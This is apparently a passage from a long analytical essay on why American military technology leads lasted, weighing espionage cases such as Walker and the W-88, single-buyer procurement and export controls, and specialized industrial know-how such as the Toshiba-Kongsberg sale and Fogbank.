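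A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a setting that changes regularly, so an eavesdropper needs both the machine and the list of settings. In early January 1968 Walker delivered settings for the KW-7 cipher machine. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship with a KW-7 on board, and Soviet experts hurried to examine it. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* concludes that the Soviet Union could decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984.

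Walker claimed that he had mostly sold expired cipher settings, though few people probably believe him, according to USNI News. Expired settings may have been almost as useful to the Soviets for learning whether the Americans had found their submarines. A navy that has recorded years of enemy radio traffic can use old settings to decipher it later, including messages that give a submarine's position.

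The US Navy had worked hard to hide how well it could track submarines. According to Cote, ships and aircraft pursuing a submarine that SOSUS had detected used only passive sensors, which would not alert the crew. They often trained against diesel-powered trawlers, which sound much like a submarine using its snorkel. The secrecy also made SOSUS less useful, because intelligence officers were reluctant to share its data with the forces that needed it. The network became much more useful to those forces in the 1980s, when they gained more control over it.

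In Cote's account, Soviet naval exercises shifted in the mid and late 1970s from operating in distant oceans to protecting missile submarines near home. American analysts could not explain the change until they learned of Walker's spying, which had shown Moscow how vulnerable those submarines were. Cote's source for this link is a comment at a symposium by Rich Haver, a naval intelligence official. Cote acknowledges that there is little documentation of Soviet motives.

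Other writers make the same connection on similar evidence. Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, quotes a history of Soviet submarine design that says the navy cancelled a fast new submarine, fully designed by 1975, because a new doctrine gave quietness higher priority relative to speed. Rule calls this an obvious reference to Walker's information, but the quoted passage does not mention Walker. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history of SOSUS, says more cautiously that Walker's ring helped Soviet intelligence learn of the network and its success.

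There are two reasons to doubt that Walker's spying explains everything. Soviet engineers were already developing the long-range missile that let submarines stay near home before Walker approached the embassy. And the American advantage was not entirely secret. In 1965 Robert Morse, the US Navy's research chief, discussed it in testimony to Congress and agreed that the Soviets would eventually take the same steps to quiet their submarines, because there was "no real magic in the technology". Walker added proof, from the navy's own messages, of how often and how easily the Americans were tracking Soviet boats.

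Knowing about the problem did not let the Soviet Union solve it quickly. The Victor III appeared 11 years after Walker's first sale, and the Akula 17 years after. CSBA says the American advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s, and attributes this both to Walker and to quieting technology that the Soviet Union obtained elsewhere, including the imported machine tools used to make the Akula's propellers.

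For up to 17 years, the United States relied on a secret it had already lost, and American counterintelligence apparently had no idea that the ring existed. The FBI caught Walker in 1985 only because his former wife reported him, and even then an agent initially filed her story away as not worth pursuing.

### China and the W-88

In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. According to the House Select Committee (1999), China took information on the W-70, a warhead that could serve as a neutron bomb, from the Livermore laboratory in the late 1970s, and also obtained information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee conceded that an exact copy of the W-88 would present "considerable technical challenges", but judged that China could use parts of the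 design in its own small warheads.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999) reports that in 1992 American agencies saw signs of lighter warheads in Chinese nuclear tests and doubted that Chinese scientists could have designed them unaided. In 1995 a Chinese man gave American officials a secret Chinese document that contained classified details of the American W-88 warhead. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, but nobody has explained why China would want to reveal such a theft.

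American intelligence agencies were more cautious than the committee. *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's programme and helped it avoid less promising designs. But the agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they could not separate the effect of spying from that of published information, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own research. They thought China was more likely to use American information to guide its own designs than to copy a warhead.

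The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen device, argued in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* that China would not build the W-88 even if it had every detail of the design. The warhead has to fit inside a narrow cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base. That shape lets it fall very accurately through wind, which matters for hitting missile silos but not for destroying cities in retaliation. A country that wanted only to retaliate would gain little from the narrow cone, and would have to add ballast or build a more difficult warhead to use it. It would also have to make the electronics, the fuzes and the equipment for storing tritium, and test the result.

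Garwin and Panofsky (1999), in *Nuclear Secrets*, rejected the Cox committee's claim that theft had put Chinese designs "on a par" with American ones. They wrote that China had tested a device based on principles somewhat similar to the W-88's, but that it was larger and nothing showed that it came directly from stolen information. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, complained that haste had left errors in its report. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he pointed out that the report wrongly said the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb.

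Garwin and Panofsky thought it unlikely that the roughly 20 Chinese warheads able to reach the United States would more than double in the next few decades, but China has since built several times that number and put multiple warheads on some of its missiles. That expansion reflects a decision to have a larger force and does not show how much China owed to stolen designs.

The dates give a limited indication of how much the thefts helped China. The W-88's design was about 25 years old in 1999, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat* cites an American official who said China had tested its own version between 1992 and 1995. So China was still roughly 20 years behind, even with whatever help it got from spies. Its breakthrough in smaller warheads may have come earlier, with a test in December 1984. The committee dated the W-88 theft to between 1984 and 1992,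 so that information probably arrived too late to have caused the breakthrough, though the earlier W-70 theft could have contributed.

### Stolen files and wreckage

Spies can now copy large amounts of design data over computer networks. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, but the most sensitive files were on computers without an internet connection. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and Der Spiegel published in 2015, listed radar details, engine drawings and maps of the heat around the exhaust among the stolen data. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft.

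The thefts did not give China a quick copy. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled its basic shape before or soon after the 2009 report. The J-35 looks more like the F-35, but it was still in early production in late 2025, 16 years after the breach became public. The F-35 took 15 years to get from its demonstrator's first flight to service. Part of the J-35's delay came from uncertainty over whether China's armed forces wanted it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how useful the files were to Chinese engineers.

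Such files may help a defender more than a manufacturer, because a defender can use them without being able to build an F-35. Maps of exhaust heat can help it design an infrared seeker, and details of a radar can help it jam that radar.

China may also have had pieces of a stealth aircraft. Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff during the Kosovo war, told the Associated Press in 2011 that local farmers had sold Chinese agents parts of the F-117 shot down in 1999. A fragment can reveal what a coating contains, but it is little help in making the coating or calculating the shape of a different aircraft.

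### Ufimtsev's open book

Pyotr Ufimtsev's theory is a test of the opposite case, because the Soviet Union published it. To predict a radar echo, engineers calculate the electric currents that radar waves create in an aircraft's skin. The usual approximation treats each point on the skin as part of an endless flat sheet, which works in the middle of a panel but fails near the edge. Ufimtsev worked out the extra current near the edge and added the waves it gives off to the predicted echo.

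This correction, like the echo from a badly fitting panel, hardly matters on an ordinary aircraft. But once designers have tilted the flat surfaces away from the radar, the edges can supply most of the remaining echo, and an engineer who cannot calculate their contribution can no longer predict that echo.

The book appeared in Moscow in 1962, apparently because officials saw no important military use for it, and a US Air Force translation followed in 1971. Ben Rich, who later ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, credited the book in his memoir with helping his engineers predict the radar echo of what became the F-117. Soviet engineers could have read the theory nine years before the translation appeared, but the Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft.

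Ufimtsev's book shows that the physics was not secret, but the theory was only part of the method. The computer programs, coatings and flight controls that turned it into an aircraft were American secrets, and the book doesn't show how much those secrets were worth.

### What secrecy can explain

These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that the leads lasted because the method was secret. Fuchs supplied the most complete description of a method in any of them, and the best estimates are that it saved the Soviet Union two years or less. Nobody can set a similar limit for China, because its gains from theft can't be separated from its gains from research. In both cases, much of the benefit came from learning which approaches to avoid, which saves a capable rival time but is of little use to a country without the necessary factories.

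No public record shows that a rival obtained full instructions for making American stealth coatings or quieting a submarine, so those secrets may have been worth more than the bomb design. The cases also cannot show how much slower the Soviet Union would have been if every American project had leaked as much as Los Alamos did and the Soviet Union had lacked the industry to use what it learned.

Secrecy about vulnerability is the best-supported explanation. If the Soviet navy did not make quietness a high priority until about 1975, as the cancelled submarine suggests, it then took nine years to produce the Akula. With the same priority in 1965, the year Morse testified, it might have had such a submarine by 1974. By this reasoning, secrecy delayed a quiet Soviet submarine by up to ten years. The delay was probably shorter, because Soviet yards might not have been able to do the work a decade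 earlier, and Haas's evidence that the Victor II of 1972 already had its machinery on rafts suggests that some quieting began before 1975.

Such a secret can be worth more than a blueprint because it affects a rival's priorities. A state that knows it is behind will put people and money into catching up, even without the plans, but if it doesn't know how exposed it is, it may spend the same money on speed or on more submarines. The US Navy could keep this kind of secret for years in peacetime because listening leaves no trace. In a war, the first unexplained sinkings would have begun to give it away.

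## A single buyer: how government purchasing limits the spread of weapons

Technology spreads through sales as well as leaks. Airlines and phone companies around the world buy from whoever makes the best equipment, and firms in many countries compete for their business. Only governments buy missile submarines, and the lack of a commercial market may have slowed America's rivals even where they understood the physics.

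A market with a single buyer is a monopsony. Smith (2022) points out in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* that a government is usually the only buyer of major weapons in its own country, though other governments may want them too. The same government often pays for the research, decides which foreign sales to permit, helps market the weapons abroad and sometimes owns the company that makes them.

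Monopsony, a market with a single buyer, is easy to confuse with three other features of the arms trade: purely military use, high price and export control. Tanks have only military uses, but dozens of governments buy them. Airliners can cost more than $100 million each, and hundreds of airlines buy them. Export controls can also apply to products with many customers, such as night-vision equipment that hunters buy. Under American law on arms exports, as published by GovInfo, officials must consider whether an export would contribute to an arms race or support terrorism. A stealth bomber has one buyer, no civilian use, a very high price and strict export controls, so it is hard to tell which of these protected the American lead.

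### How one buyer could slow the spread

In the proposed mechanism, the government and its supplier depend on each other. A shipyard that builds nuclear submarines can use its specialized equipment for little else, so it needs the navy's orders as much as the navy needs the yard. Because the navy pays for the design work and is the only customer, it can largely set the terms, including who sees the drawings.

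When a company depends on one government's orders, that government can forbid it to sell abroad without much resistance, because the company would lose more from a dispute with its customer than from the ban. A company with many foreign customers would fight such a ban.

Finally, if civilian customers want a product, a foreign company can develop its own version and recover the cost from sales. Without those customers, the rival government has to pay for all the development itself. Suppose a stealth aircraft costs $30 billion to develop and each copy costs $100 million to build. Including development, a country that buys 1,000 pays $130 million for each, and a country that buys 100 pays $400 million. If civilian sales covered nine-tenths of the development cost, the country buying 100 would also pay $130 million for each.

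### Do military technologies spread more slowly?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that a military innovation spreads more slowly if each unit is expensive, if the technology has no commercial basis, or if armed forces must reorganize to use it. Few countries can copy something as costly, complex and purely military as stealth. Railways also had great military value in the nineteenth century, because they could move whole armies, but businesses that wanted to ship goods quickly helped pay for dense networks in many countries. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph in war, but its advantage did not last because every European country had access to all three at about the same time.

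Stealth and railways differ in many ways besides who bought them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a civilian market. Horowitz also calls stealth an outlier, harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few hundred years. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast military technologies usually spread.

Railways also spread slowly worldwide. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates that they reached countries an average of 75 years after their invention for freight and 78 for passengers. Even among the fastest tenth of countries, the delay could be as long as 17 years for freight and 37 for passengers. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it was a determined superpower, while the railway estimates cover ordinary countries too. Railways eventually reached most of the world, whereas only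 nine states have nuclear weapons today.

A comparison within the same period gives Horowitz more support. Fink and colleagues date the internet to 1983, the year the F-117 entered service, and estimate that it took an average of six years to reach the 43 countries for which they have good estimates. Stealth aircraft took 33 years to enter service in a second country. But technologies with civilian demand can also spread slowly. Solar cells date from 1954, and the average delay for solar power was 56 years. On this evidence, fewer countries adopt a technology that has only military uses, but the lack of civilian uses may not delay the leader's main rival for long.

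The best statistical evidence against the general claim comes from patents. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, studied about 17,700 inventions that 35 large military suppliers and agencies patented between 2006 and 2010, 2,112 of them military. He counted how often later patents cited each one, a common measure of how far a patent's knowledge has spread. After adjusting for differences such as the breadth of the invention, he found that military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations than civilian ones, a difference that could be due to chance. His margin of error runs from about 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more, which rules out a large gap.

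But patents are a poor measure of whether a rival can field a weapon. Governments keep their most sensitive inventions out of published patents, and citation counts include companies citing their own earlier work. Schmid's citation data also came from American, European, Japanese and international patent offices, not Russian or Chinese ones. His result is good evidence that defence work in general is not sealed off from other research, but it reveals little about stealth coatings or warheads. Schmid himself says stealth has not led to many later inventions.

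### The F-22, which Congress would not let allies buy

The F-22 is the clearest case of the United States keeping a weapon to itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*, Australia, Japan and Israel all expressed interest in buying it. But an amendment named after David Obey, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, barred the government from spending money to approve or license a sale of the F-22 to any foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2013) found that Congress had passed similar language every year since 1998.

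*Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery, 2009) set out the arguments for and against the sale as American orders were coming to an end. Exports would have kept the production line open, spread the fixed costs over more aircraft and let Japanese and American pilots fly the same fighter. But Japanese military personnel had leaked secret data on the American Aegis weapon system in 2002. Japanese companies might also have used what they learned to compete with American ones, and South Korea might have wanted F-22s to match Japan's.

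Congress imposed the ban, not the Air Force, which was the buyer. Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery report that the Defense Department was officially neutral and that senior leaders had hinted they favoured sales. In 2006 the House of Representatives proposed to repeal the ban, but opponents of repeal won in negotiations with the Senate. The F-22 might have had several buyers without the law, so export control made the Air Force its only buyer.

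The F-22's design also made it hard to export. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan* quotes General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, as saying that the F-22, unlike the F-35, "was not designed from the outset to be exported". He thought it would be very expensive to make a version that could be released even to Japan. Designers who expect only one customer have no reason to make sensitive parts easy to remove.

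The ban on F-22 exports probably did little to extend the American lead over China. The United States would not have sold the aircraft to China anyway, so the ban could help only by preventing leaks through allies, and there is no way to know how many it prevented. China's J-20 entered service 11 years after the F-22 did. Refusing to sell to an ally may also encourage it to develop its own technology. Japan flew a small stealth demonstrator, the X-2, in 2016, though it might have done so even if it could have bought the F-22.

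### The F-35, which many allies fly

Like the F-22, the F-35 is purely military, expensive and complex, but the United States designed it from the start as a multinational aircraft. National Security Journal says the ban on F-22 exports made the F-35 more attractive to allies, and that NATO members, Japan, Australia and Israel have since bought it. In September 2026 the State Department approved a sale of 48 more to Saudi Arabia. Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the cost at about $500 million per aircraft, including spare engines, parts and support, and notes that Congress still had to approve the sale.

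There is little sign so far that these sales have helped rivals catch up, as they should have if having a single buyer were what protected American stealth. The F-35 entered American service in 2015, and China's nearest equivalent, the J-35, was still in early production ten years later. Two pairs of aircraft are too few to settle the question, especially as China's own priorities affected the J-35's timetable, but they do not support the idea that the number of buyers was decisive.

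A country does not learn how to make an aircraft just by buying it. In the F-22 debate, Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery expected Japan to ask for a licence to build the aircraft or a share in making it, because that would give its engineers more design knowledge. They expected the Pentagon to resist for the same reason. A finished aircraft reveals less, though an enemy could still learn from capturing one or measuring its radar echo.

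Customers also need American permission to buy the F-35, which seems to matter more than the number of customers. Extra customers can even strengthen the leader by lowering the price. In the earlier example, if allies bought another 1,000 aircraft, the price of each would fall from $130 million to $115 million for everyone.

### Sharing with Britain and Australia

The United States has shared even its submarine and nuclear technology with close allies. It ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 but restored it under a 1958 agreement, and Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, had an American reactor. British missile submarines now carry American Trident missiles with British-made warheads. American companies have also helped run Britain's warhead factories. Smith records that Lockheed Martin held 51 percent of the joint venture that operated the Atomic Weapons Establishment,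 until the British government took it back in 2021.

Australia may receive even more complete help under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In the plan the three governments announced in 2023, Australia would buy three to five American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, then build a new class based on a British design. Its partners would supply the reactors as sealed units, so Australia would not have to make nuclear fuel.

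Sharing with allies spreads the technology, but it does not end the American lead over rivals, because allies such as Britain do not use their submarines to counter American ones. Sharing does carry a risk, since each partner adds people and computers from which rivals could obtain secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed bomb design information to the Soviet Union. Sharing also shows that a country can acquire these weapons much more easily if the leading country wants it to have them.

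Even with help, an ally needs its own factories. Smith describes three British projects, each with a monopoly contractor, to renew the sites that build submarines, reactor cores and warheads. They ran 1.7 to 6.3 years late and together cost £1.35 billion more than planned.

### What a single buyer costs

In textbook theory, a single buyer can push prices down. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Monopsony* (1973) complained that the government had broad power to dictate terms to its suppliers. The association represented those suppliers, and there are good reasons to doubt that the government's power is so great. Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) argues that foreign threats and domestic politics largely decide how much the Pentagon buys, and that the Pentagon must still pay its suppliers enough to keep them producing.

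There are also few suppliers. Development costs are so high that the company with the largest order has the lowest cost per weapon, and smaller competitors drop out. The Pentagon's accounting and disclosure rules are expensive to follow, which discourages new companies from entering. Smith cites Pentagon figures for 2021 in which companies competed for 90 percent of contracts by number but only 52 percent by value. For major weapons systems the rates were 15 to 40 percent. *Perspectives on non-competitive defence spending* (2016), from the Single Source Regulations Office, likewise describes buying from a single supplier as a prominent feature of British defence.

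Weak competition is one reason weapons arrive late and over budget. Politicians, officers and companies all gain from underestimating the cost of a new project, because a realistic figure might stop it from starting. By July 2021 the F-35 was eight years late and $165 billion over its original cost estimate, although it had many buyers.

A single buyer can also damage an industry by stopping its orders. In 2009 Lockheed Martin employed 3,351 people on the F-22, and perhaps 25,000 more worked for its suppliers. According to Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery, most of these workers were by then doing fairly routine assembly, while the aircraft had needed more design and engineering skill earlier. If no new design follows, these rarer skills are therefore at risk years before the production line closes. Small orders can also deter suppliers, and the US Navy found some reluctant to work on submarine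 noise.

### The Soviet Union was a single buyer too

The Soviet state was also the only domestic buyer of its weapons, and it owned the factories that made them. Because both countries had a single buyer, this cannot explain why the United States led, but it might help explain why a lead lasted, since neither side could buy the other's best weapons on a commercial market.

Horowitz suggests that the difference arose because Soviet defence industry was good at adopting and perfecting existing technologies, but central control made real innovation harder. That could explain why the United States was often first, but not why its leads lasted, since a country that is good at adopting other people's inventions should catch up quickly.

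The Soviet Union matched some American weapons within a few years. It tested a true hydrogen bomb three years after the United States and fielded missiles with several independently aimed warheads less than six years after. Like stealth aircraft, these weapons had no civilian customers, yet the Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft. Its submarines took 17 or 18 years to become as quiet as Thresher's class. Government purchasing was much the same in every case, so something else must explain the different delays, perhaps what Soviet factories could make or what Soviet leaders wanted.

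## Specialized industry and manufacturing know-how

A specialized industrial base is the set of yards, plants, suppliers and machines that exist mainly to make one class of weapon. If this base kept the United States ahead, a rival with the physics, the drawings and plenty of money should still have needed years to catch up. The United States should also have found it hard to restart production of anything it had stopped making, because skills fade when nobody uses them.

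Workers hold much of the know-how. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their peak productivity, and that the hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years' experience. No one knows more than a small part of a modern weapon. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union enough information to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but a defector from the F-35 project could explain only a fraction of the aircraft.

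Suppliers also have know-how. A submarine yard buys many of its pumps, valves and pipe fittings from other companies, and one bad part can disable the vessel. Navy Times' *Secret weld* (2016) describes how defective pipe parts, probably worth $10,000 or less each, kept the $2.7 billion submarine USS Minnesota in overhaul for nearly two years. Replacing a supplier can be difficult. According to The War Zone's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results*, a metallurgist at a Tacoma foundry admitted to falsifying strength tests on submarine steel for 36 years, yet both American yards that build nuclear submarines went on using the foundry's steel.

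### An unsatisfactory programme that stayed ahead

In 1968 the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the navy's work on submarine noise and judged it unsatisfactory. At the time, American submarines had a large acoustic advantage over Soviet ones.

According to the board's now-declassified report, the state of the art in quieting was in a few people's heads. Noise levels differed more among submarines of the same period than the trend had changed between 1961 and 1967. Differences in design may explain some of that spread, but it also suggests that the yards had no reliable method for building quiet boats. Equipment makers preferred commercial work, presumably because the navy ordered few items and made difficult demands.

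The board thought the navy could use known techniques to make even the quietest boat 2 to 4 decibels quieter in some frequency ranges. If sound spreads equally in all directions, that would shorten the range at which an enemy can hear the boat by 21 to 37 percent.

USS Gurnard, a Sturgeon-class submarine, was noisy because of many small faults in parts from suppliers rather than one large one. Workers at the San Francisco Bay Naval Shipyard laid it down in December 1964 and launched it in May 1967, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gurnard II*. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* lists failed bearings, noisy valves and faulty mounts among the common causes of noise on its ships.

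Small faults matter because their noise adds up. Suppose a submarine should have a source level of 120 decibels, but ten faulty items each add noise of 115 decibels. Together they raise the total to about 126 decibels and double the range at which an enemy can hear the submarine. Repairing one of the ten lowers the total by only a third of a decibel. To get the full benefit, the navy has to find and fix nearly all of them, which may mean dealing with ten companies.

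The 1968 findings partly support the idea that know-how protected the American lead. If American experts struggled to pass their knowledge on to American yards, a Soviet spy with a set of drawings would have struggled too. But a programme this uneven can't have been impossible to match. The panel's job was to look for faults, so its verdict may be harsh, but its finding about known techniques is hard to dismiss. A mediocre effort could keep the United States ahead as long as the Soviet navy put speed ahead of quietness.

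### Propeller machines from Japan and Norway

The Soviet Union could also buy part of the industrial base it lacked. In the autumn of 1979 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading company to find a seller of computer-controlled milling machines. The company approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Wicken (1988) recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* that the Soviet buyers insisted on control units from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, and on a quality that Western export rules did not allow.

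Western governments coordinated these rules through a committee called COCOM. It allowed companies to sell the Soviet Union control units that could move a machine along two axes at once, which is enough to cut a curve on a flat surface. A propeller blade twists as well as curves, so the cutter has to move in three directions and tilt at the same time. Toshiba's machines, which were two storeys high, could control nine axes at once and shape propellers at least 9 metres across.

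Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. Toshiba Machine's share was about $17 million for four machines. The companies told their governments that they were exporting a less capable two-axis system for civilian use in Leningrad, and customs officers in Japan and Norway had no practical way to check this claim.

Toshiba Machine delivered the four machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and two were in place by December 1983. It also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for $10.7 million in an April 1983 deal, and disguised them as drilling equipment. All four were working by late 1984, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The sales were exposed after Hitori Kumagai, the trading company's representative in Moscow, lost his job and wrote to COCOM in December 1985.

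The scandal broke in 1987. A member of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Critics alleged that the sale had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and had cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. Estimates that far apart suggest that nobody had a reliable way to measure the damage. If "twenty times quieter" refers to sound power, it means a reduction of 13 decibels, which would cut the distance at which an American crew could hear a submarine by more than three-quarters.

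The timing rules out much of this. The Victor III appeared in 1978–79, more than a year before the contract and about four years before the first machines were in place, so Soviet engineers must have made it quieter without them.

The milling machines could have helped make the Akula class quieter. The first boat appeared in 1984, so the Baltic yard may have had just enough time to cut its propeller on them, and it had more time for later boats. But engineers must have designed the Akula's hull and machinery years before, and the machines could not have reduced noise from equipment such as pumps. The dates fit Cote's view that the Victor III's propeller still produced tones after Soviet engineers had dealt with much of the machinery noise. Tekmashimport began looking for the machines at about the time the Victor III entered service, when the propeller would have been the obvious next thing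 to improve.

Gilli and Gilli report that John Walker's spy ring had helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made their propellers, but that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use the information. In this case, the lack of suitable machines had protected the American lead better than secrecy had. After signing a contract for more accurate machines, the Soviet Union took about three years to get the first ones running.

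The buyers obtained skill as well as hardware. The deal included design software, spare parts and five years of service. Employees of both sellers travelled to Leningrad to help start up the machines, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators. Tacit knowledge usually spreads this way. Specialized machines protect a lead only while everyone who can make them refuses to sell. An American company might have refused such a sale, but two companies in allied countries could supply what the Soviet yard needed.

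### Relearning Fogbank

The United States has also had to recover its own lost know-how. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which produces American warheads, needed a classified material code-named Fogbank to refurbish the W76 missile warhead. Its predecessors had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but the plant had since closed, few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

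In March 2007 engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank, but the final tests revealed problems with the material. That September the NNSA made Fogbank one of its highest priorities, but the next attempt also failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The engineers found a workable method about a year later. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2009 that the agency had spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

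Gilli and Gilli cite the Fogbank episode as evidence that even the inventor of a technology can struggle to copy it. They write that the navy spent ten years and more than $90 million on the work, although the NNSA was responsible for it. The whole refurbishment programme took about ten years to reach its first delivery, and GAO's figures suggest that problems with Fogbank delayed the warhead by about a year.

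Sources also disagree about what caused the delay. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that the retirement of experienced staff had made it harder to recreate production from scratch. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. A commentary from the Center argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO did find that the NNSA had failed to carry out its risk-reduction plan effectively. But the agency needed that plan only because it no longer knew how to make the material. Better managers might have avoided the delay by starting sooner, but their engineers would still have had to relearn the process.

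Fogbank is weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody can write down, because the NNSA probably could have recorded some of what it lost. A rival who stole the surviving files would have been missing the same steps, so the gaps in the records would have hindered imitation much as a missing skill would. Better records could have prevented those gaps, but a country can preserve a skill only by continuing to practise it.

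The F-22 gives a sense, on a larger scale, of what it costs to stop practising. The United States ended production in 2011, and a 2017 study for the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion. That is about $50 million for each of another 194 aircraft, or a quarter of their price, before any were built. The estimate covers tools and suppliers for a new production line as well as lost skill.

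### Could China copy its way to an F-22?

Gilli and Gilli use cases like these to challenge an old idea in international relations, that a country starting behind has an advantage because it can copy what others have paid to invent. They argue that copying is quick and cheap only if the imitator's industry can use what it obtains and the inventor's knowledge is easy to transfer. In their view, both conditions held around 1900 but have become much harder to meet because weapons are now so complex.

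A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts that could interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

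Their historical comparison is with HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made its predecessors obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval leaders had held back research on turbines and long-range guns. Yet it matched the design within three to five years, partly because its civilian steel and chemical industries could make better armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

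China had more help but, according to Gilli and Gilli, less success. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon computers, including stealth fighter designs, and Russia and Israel gave it technical help. Yet its J-20 fighter was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and Chinese media reported problems with the plane's flight-control software.

China had the most difficulty with engines. The gas in a jet turbine can be hotter than the blades' melting point, so each blade needs fine cooling holes and an almost flawless casting. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre can affect whether the parts work together. Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat that impurities in the casting and variations in the holes are among the tiny errors that can ruin an engine. Stolen designs may be out of date or leave out the production steps that prevent such errors.

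China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. An engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know what caused the problems. At one point, Chinese engines in the J-11, a fighter based on the Russian Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's own engines. In 2011, the National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* judged two Chinese fighters of the previous generation roughly equal to those in advanced air forces, but noted that both still used Russian engines.

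This evidence is strong for engines but weaker for the overall benefit of copying. Gilli and Gilli calculate that imitation saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. They also note that each aircraft took about 20 years to develop. But American companies had already built several stealth aircraft when they finished the F-22, while Chinese industry started with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China had much more to learn in the same time, which may mean that foreign knowledge helped a great deal.

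Some of the help came through legitimate business. Testimony to a US congressional commission (USCC, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*) says that Western aircraft companies with joint factories in China taught workers there to machine parts accurately, weld well and assemble aircraft carefully. Gilli and Gilli agree that this made Chinese industry better able to use foreign technology. Companies can therefore transfer tacit knowledge across borders by sending people to teach it, even if hackers cannot steal it.

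### The replies

The most common objection Gilli and Gilli heard came from political scientists, who thought a determined state would find a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli answered that mastering some production techniques takes long experience, however badly a government wants the result. Japan, for example, had excellent civilian industry and decades of cooperation with American arms companies, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

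Robert Farley, a political scientist, pointed out that China was still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little when one side is hiding and the other is searching, since a small dimple in a submarine's hull near its sonar can reveal the submarine. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because a less stealthy fighter can still threaten American tankers.

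Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article later in 2019. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), in the journal International Security, contains their responses and a reply from Gilli and Gilli. Part of the dispute is about which technologies to generalise from. Gilli and Gilli had criticised Horowitz's work on the spread of military technology, quoted him as an example of the belief that copying hardware is easy, and cited his warning that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". But Horowitz had also called stealth an outlier among military technologies. If stealth is an outlier, the J-20 is a poor guide to how quickly China could copy other weapons.

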